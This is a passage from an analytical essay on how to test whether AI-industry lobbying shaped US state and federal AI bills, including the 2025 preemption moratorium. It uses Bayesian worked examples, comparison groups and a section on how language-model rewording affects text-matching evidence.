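The first comparison group is bills that nobody lobbied on. Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin record lobbying positions bill by bill, so a researcher can find AI bills on which no organisation took a side. If a clause is as common in those bills as in heavily lobbied ones, it probably spreads without much help from lobbyists.

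The second is clauses that industry opposed. If these resemble industry documents as closely as the clauses industry wanted, the search is probably detecting a shared subject. Companies' letters often quote the provisions they object to.

The third is opponents' model bills, tested at the same threshold. Pham and colleagues tested the Lawyers' Committee's template this way and found more matches for it than for Workday's.

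The compared bills should also come from similar states. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found that younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states introduce the most AI bills. Kim's Georgia Tech dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, found that an AI bill was significantly more likely to pass if its sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. Bills with more co-sponsors also did better. A researcher who compared a lobbied bill from California with an unlobbied one from Wyoming could mistake any of these differences for an effect of lobbying.

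Finally, the study should report every search, including those that found nothing. McKay's 866 groups and 564 amendments make about 488,000 possible pairs. If one in 10,000 unrelated pairs looked alike by chance, there would be about 49 false matches, and a report that showed only the ten closest matches could consist entirely of false ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a state bill contains a clause that narrows the reach of an AI law, and a trade group's draft contains a similar one. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the researcher starts with a probability of 0.30, based on similar bills, that the clause came from the industry draft and 0.70 that both texts drew on a public statute. The researcher then multiplies the odds by the strength of each piece of evidence, as in process tracing.

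| Evidence | How much likelier under industry drafting | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Ten matching sentences | 2 times | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| A distinctive phrase found in no earlier public text | 25 times | 21.4 | 0.96 |

Ten matching sentences add little evidence because two drafters working from the same statute would often write them independently. Nearly all the evidence comes from one phrase, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the search for earlier uses of it.

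If the phrase also appears in an older public bill, both drafters could have taken it from there. The phrase is then about equally likely under either explanation, and the probability of industry drafting drops back to 0.46. If the older bill also matches the ten sentences better than the trade group's draft does, the text as a whole becomes evidence against industry drafting. If the text is half as likely under industry drafting as under the other explanation, the probability falls to 0.18, below where it started. An older bill that few drafters would have seen lowers the probability less. If the phrase is still three times as likely under industry drafting, the probability is 0.72.

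The result also depends on the starting probability. Only 1.4 per cent of the bills in the ACLU and Brown study matched any of three known templates, and a researcher who started at 0.014 would reach 0.42 with the same evidence. That starting probability is probably too low for a bill that already looks suspicious, since many industry drafts are private, but a study should show its result for several starting probabilities.

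The example also omits some rival explanations. Suppose 0.05 of the initial probability belongs to a shared adviser, such as a law firm that supplied language to both the trade group and the sponsor. The matching sentences and the phrase are as likely under that explanation as under industry drafting, so they don't help distinguish the two. The probability of industry drafting ends at 0.83, with 0.14 for the adviser. Only evidence from outside the text, such as an email or an interview, could change their relative probability.

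The researcher also counts part of the evidence twice if the distinctive phrase appears in one of the ten matching sentences. The simplest fix is to remove that sentence before counting the others.

### AI-written text

Language models weaken the evidence from both finding a match and finding none. A lobbyist can ask a model to reword a draft for each sponsor, so that fifty legislators receive fifty versions with the same legal effect. Suppose an industry draft would normally leave ten matching sentences 60 per cent of the time, and a common public statute 30 per cent of the time. Finding no match would then lower the probability of industry drafting from 0.30 to 0.20. If half of the industry drafts that would have matched are first reworded by a model, the industry rate falls to 30 per cent, the same as for the public statute. The search result then no longer helps the researcher tell the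 two sources apart, whether or not it finds a match.

Models can also make unrelated texts look alike. Two legislative aides who have never met may ask the same model for a clause that pauses state AI laws and get the same unusual phrase. Suppose the phrase appears in 50 per cent of bills that come from the industry draft and 2 per cent of others, which gives the ratio of 25 used above. If 30 per cent of the other drafters start from a model that produces the phrase one time in five, the phrase appears in 7.4 per cent of the other bills instead of 2 per cent. The ratio then falls to about 7, and the final probability drops from 0.96 to 0.85.

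To measure how often language models produce a phrase on their own, researchers can give several models a neutral description of the clause, collect a few hundred drafts from each and count how often the phrase appears. They should use models that were available when the bill's sponsor was writing, since newer ones may have learned the phrase from the bill itself. Details specific to a company's business, such as an exemption that fits one product, are less likely to appear in a model's draft by chance, and they can remain after the text is reworded. In records requests, researchers should now ask for saved prompts and AI-generated drafts as well as emails.

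### Whether lobbying changes outcomes

Even a proven case of industry drafting leaves the second question open, but research on lobbying gives some idea of what to expect. The largest study, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), followed 98 randomly chosen federal issues for four years. According to UNC Endeavors, the researchers interviewed more than 300 people and examined 20,000 lobbying reports. They found that 60 per cent of campaigns failed to change policy, and that resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. When policy did change, it tended to change a lot.

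One reason money predicted so little is that most issues had both rich and poor groups on each side, according to the abstract of *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, a follow-up by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues. The preemption fight is similar, with Anthropic and parts of the music industry at odds with other large companies.

In *Partners in Advocacy*, Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) report that the side with more high-level government officials won 78 per cent of the time, while the side with more money from political action committees won 50 per cent. But they also argue that officials prefer to lead on issues where they expect to win, so some of the 78 per cent may reflect officials joining the likely winner rather than influencing the outcome. A "side" in this research includes everyone who wants the same result, even groups unaware of each other, so a strong side is not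 evidence of coordination.

Experiments avoid the problem of lobbyists choosing their targets, but they have covered only small requests. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists, who gave policy information to randomly chosen members of two state legislatures. Those legislators were no more likely to co-sponsor bills or tweet support. In one of the four experiments, a legislative staffer gave the same information to other legislators, and their support rose by about 4 percentage points after adjustment for which bills each group heard about. The information was evidently useful, but legislators discounted it when it came from a lobbyist.

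The bills in those experiments already existed and concerned veterans and higher education, so we can learn little from them about a company that helps write a bill at the start. Camp and colleagues also describe an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbying legislative staff over dinner changed their legislators' positions, but lobbying them in the capitol did not. That is at least a reason to take the industry-funded trips for congressional aides seriously.

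Other research does find that money matters. *Vote Buying in the US Congress* examined two decades of House votes and linked bills that narrowly passed to well-timed campaign contributions. The reasoning is that a group buying votes would buy only as many as it needed, so bought bills should cluster just above a majority. But party leaders who count votes in advance and pull bills about to fail would produce a similar cluster, so the timing of the donations is the more important evidence.

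Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Most early studies looked for changed votes and found few. Hall and Deardorff argue that votes are the wrong measure because lobbying is mainly free help for sympathetic legislators, which lets them do more on an issue without changing their minds. This would explain why lobbyists spend so much time with people who already agree with them. If they are right, a study of preemption should count amendments offered, meetings held and co-sponsors recruited, since a committed ally would have voted the same way regardless.

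### The 2025 moratorium as a test

The industry lobbied hard for the ten-year moratorium and lost by 99 votes to 1, but the order of events makes this a less clear test of its influence than it seems.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Length of ban | Attainment, by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | Large AI companies and trade groups ask the White House for preemption | | |
| 22 May | The House passes a moratorium | 10 years | 1 |
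| June | Senator Cruz's versions tie the ban to broadband funds | 10 years | 1 |
| Late June | Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agree a compromise | 5 years | 0.5 |
| 1 July | The Senate removes it | None | 0 |

Industry made its requests before the House moratorium was written, which is necessary for the requests to have influenced it. Alvarez (2025) concluded in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the Center for American Progress, that the moratorium closely matched what industry had asked for. The Center is a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium. But the moratorium had other possible sources. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had publicly proposed a "learning period moratorium" on AI regulation in 2024, and the idea suited Republicans who disliked regulation generally. Nobody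 has published a company draft of the House clause.

On 25 June Bloomberg Government credited AI leaders with persuading the administration and Republican leaders to include the ban. But the public support it described, such as posts by Marc Andreessen and the defence-technology founder Palmer Luckey, came that week, a month after the House vote. The posts are evidence of a campaign to keep the ban in the bill, but they cannot show how it got there. Private lobbying may have happened earlier.

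The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium is also misleading, because the industry may have come within one or two senators of winning a five-year ban. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats and opposed the moratorium, so four Republican defections were enough to remove it. At least four Republican senators had expressed reservations to Bloomberg News by 25 June. After Blackburn abandoned the compromise, the clause was almost certain to be removed. Its remaining supporters then had little to gain by voting to keep it, and Cruz himself voted for removal.

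Alvarez attributes the defeat mainly to drafting and procedure. A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but its provisions must concern federal spending or revenue. Cruz therefore had to attach the ban to broadband money, and critics argued that his wording put the whole $42.5 billion programme at risk, not just the $500 million the bill added. Blackburn's explanation partly supports this reading. She said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act. A year later the White House was negotiating that kind of bargain, offering to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and other measures in return for blocking state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). In September 2026 Senate negotiators combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models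 (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

But procedure explains only part of the opposition, since some objections would have applied even to a well-drafted bill. Governors and attorneys general of both parties objected to losing any state authority, and Senator Ron Johnson complained that a decade might be too long.

The defeat is weak evidence that the industry lacks power, because even a powerful lobby will lose often if most campaigns to change federal policy fail. The defeat is better evidence that industry support and allies in the White House were not enough when a few Republicans had strong reasons to refuse. Trump's December executive order later gave preemption's supporters some of what they wanted, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order.

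### Bills that never reach a vote

A lobby can also win by preventing a decision. In 1962, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz called this the second face of power, in which a group keeps an issue off the agenda and so never has to win a vote on it. The House moratorium shows a version of this because, according to Alvarez, lawmakers never called the state officials who had passed AI laws to testify about the moratorium.

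There is good evidence that lobbying matters most at this stage. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller 2022) used the position records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. Lobbying did not predict how committee members voted, but it strongly predicted which bills got onto the agenda, and lobbying against a bill was more effective than lobbying for one. These findings are correlations, and lobbies choose which bills to contest. But a lobby has little reason to spend money opposing a bill that is already likely to fail, so this selection probably makes opposition look less effective than it is.

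Together with the advantage that existing policy enjoys, this predicts different results at the federal and state levels. Preemption requires Congress to change the law, which is hard, while a company that opposes a new state AI bill only has to delay or trim it. The two best-documented state cases fit this prediction. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's SB 53 lost several provisions before it passed, "after tech industry lobbying". New York's RAISE Act lost provisions after it passed. In each case, the sponsor or governor may also have had other reasons for the changes.

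The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, opposed Connecticut's broad AI bill, SB 5, at a hearing in March 2026 and asked for a veto in May, but Governor Ned Lamont signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A veto request shows only the final disagreement, so a researcher would have to compare earlier versions of the bill to find out whether the industry had already won changes.

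A stalled bill is not necessarily an industry victory. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, studied 386 bills and found that many in rich, Democratic-leaning states did not pass. They speculated that powerful technology companies had slowed these bills down, but could not test this because their data included no measure of lobbying. They also found that 38.6 per cent of bills on responsible governance had passed, compared with 15.5 per cent of those on transparency and trust. Companies may resist transparency and trust bills more, but legislators also find it easier to agree on rules for how governments themselves use AI.

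Colorado offers the best chance of a proper test. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI Act with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Observers disagree about how much the state gave up. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) described a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world results.

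A researcher could settle part of this by listing every duty in the 2024 Act, using testimony and letters to mark which ones business groups opposed, and checking which ones survived. If, hypothetically, 12 of 15 opposed duties disappeared, compared with 6 of 20 others, the gap of 50 percentage points would suggest industry influence. But businesses tend to oppose the most expensive duties, and the state might have dropped those for its own reasons, so the researcher should next compare opposed and unopposed duties of similar cost.

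### A scale of claims

Much of the confusion in reporting on influence comes from using verbs that are stronger than the evidence supports. Each claim below needs its own kind of proof.

| Claim about a group | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Took a position | A dated letter, comment or testimony | The trade group's request for a veto in Connecticut |
| Worked for it | Lobbying or spending records, plus a known position | The American Innovators Network's campaign against the RAISE Act |
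| Had access | A calendar, guest list or travel form | The ITI Institute's trip for congressional aides |
| Supplied text | A draft, and proof that an official received it | Anthropic's draft federal bill |
| Got text into a bill | An earlier draft with distinctive wording, and rival sources ruled out or a sponsor's admission | Workday's draft |
| Got what it wanted | A final law compared with an earlier request | New York's move to California's framework, for companies that wanted one standard |
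| Caused the outcome | Evidence of what would have happened without the group | No published case on AI preemption |

Not every group goes through the rows in order. A company can get what it wanted without doing anything, and text it supplied can have no effect, as with Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047, which was vetoed.

For the last row, comparison cases can only approximate what would have happened without the group. For the moratorium, a researcher might look for similar clauses that Republican leaders put into budget bills without an industry campaign. If leaders often did so, the AI companies may have had little effect. If they almost never did, the companies' requests are a more likely cause. Until somebody makes that comparison, the public record supports only the claim that AI companies asked for a moratorium, campaigned for it and had it in the House bill for about six weeks.
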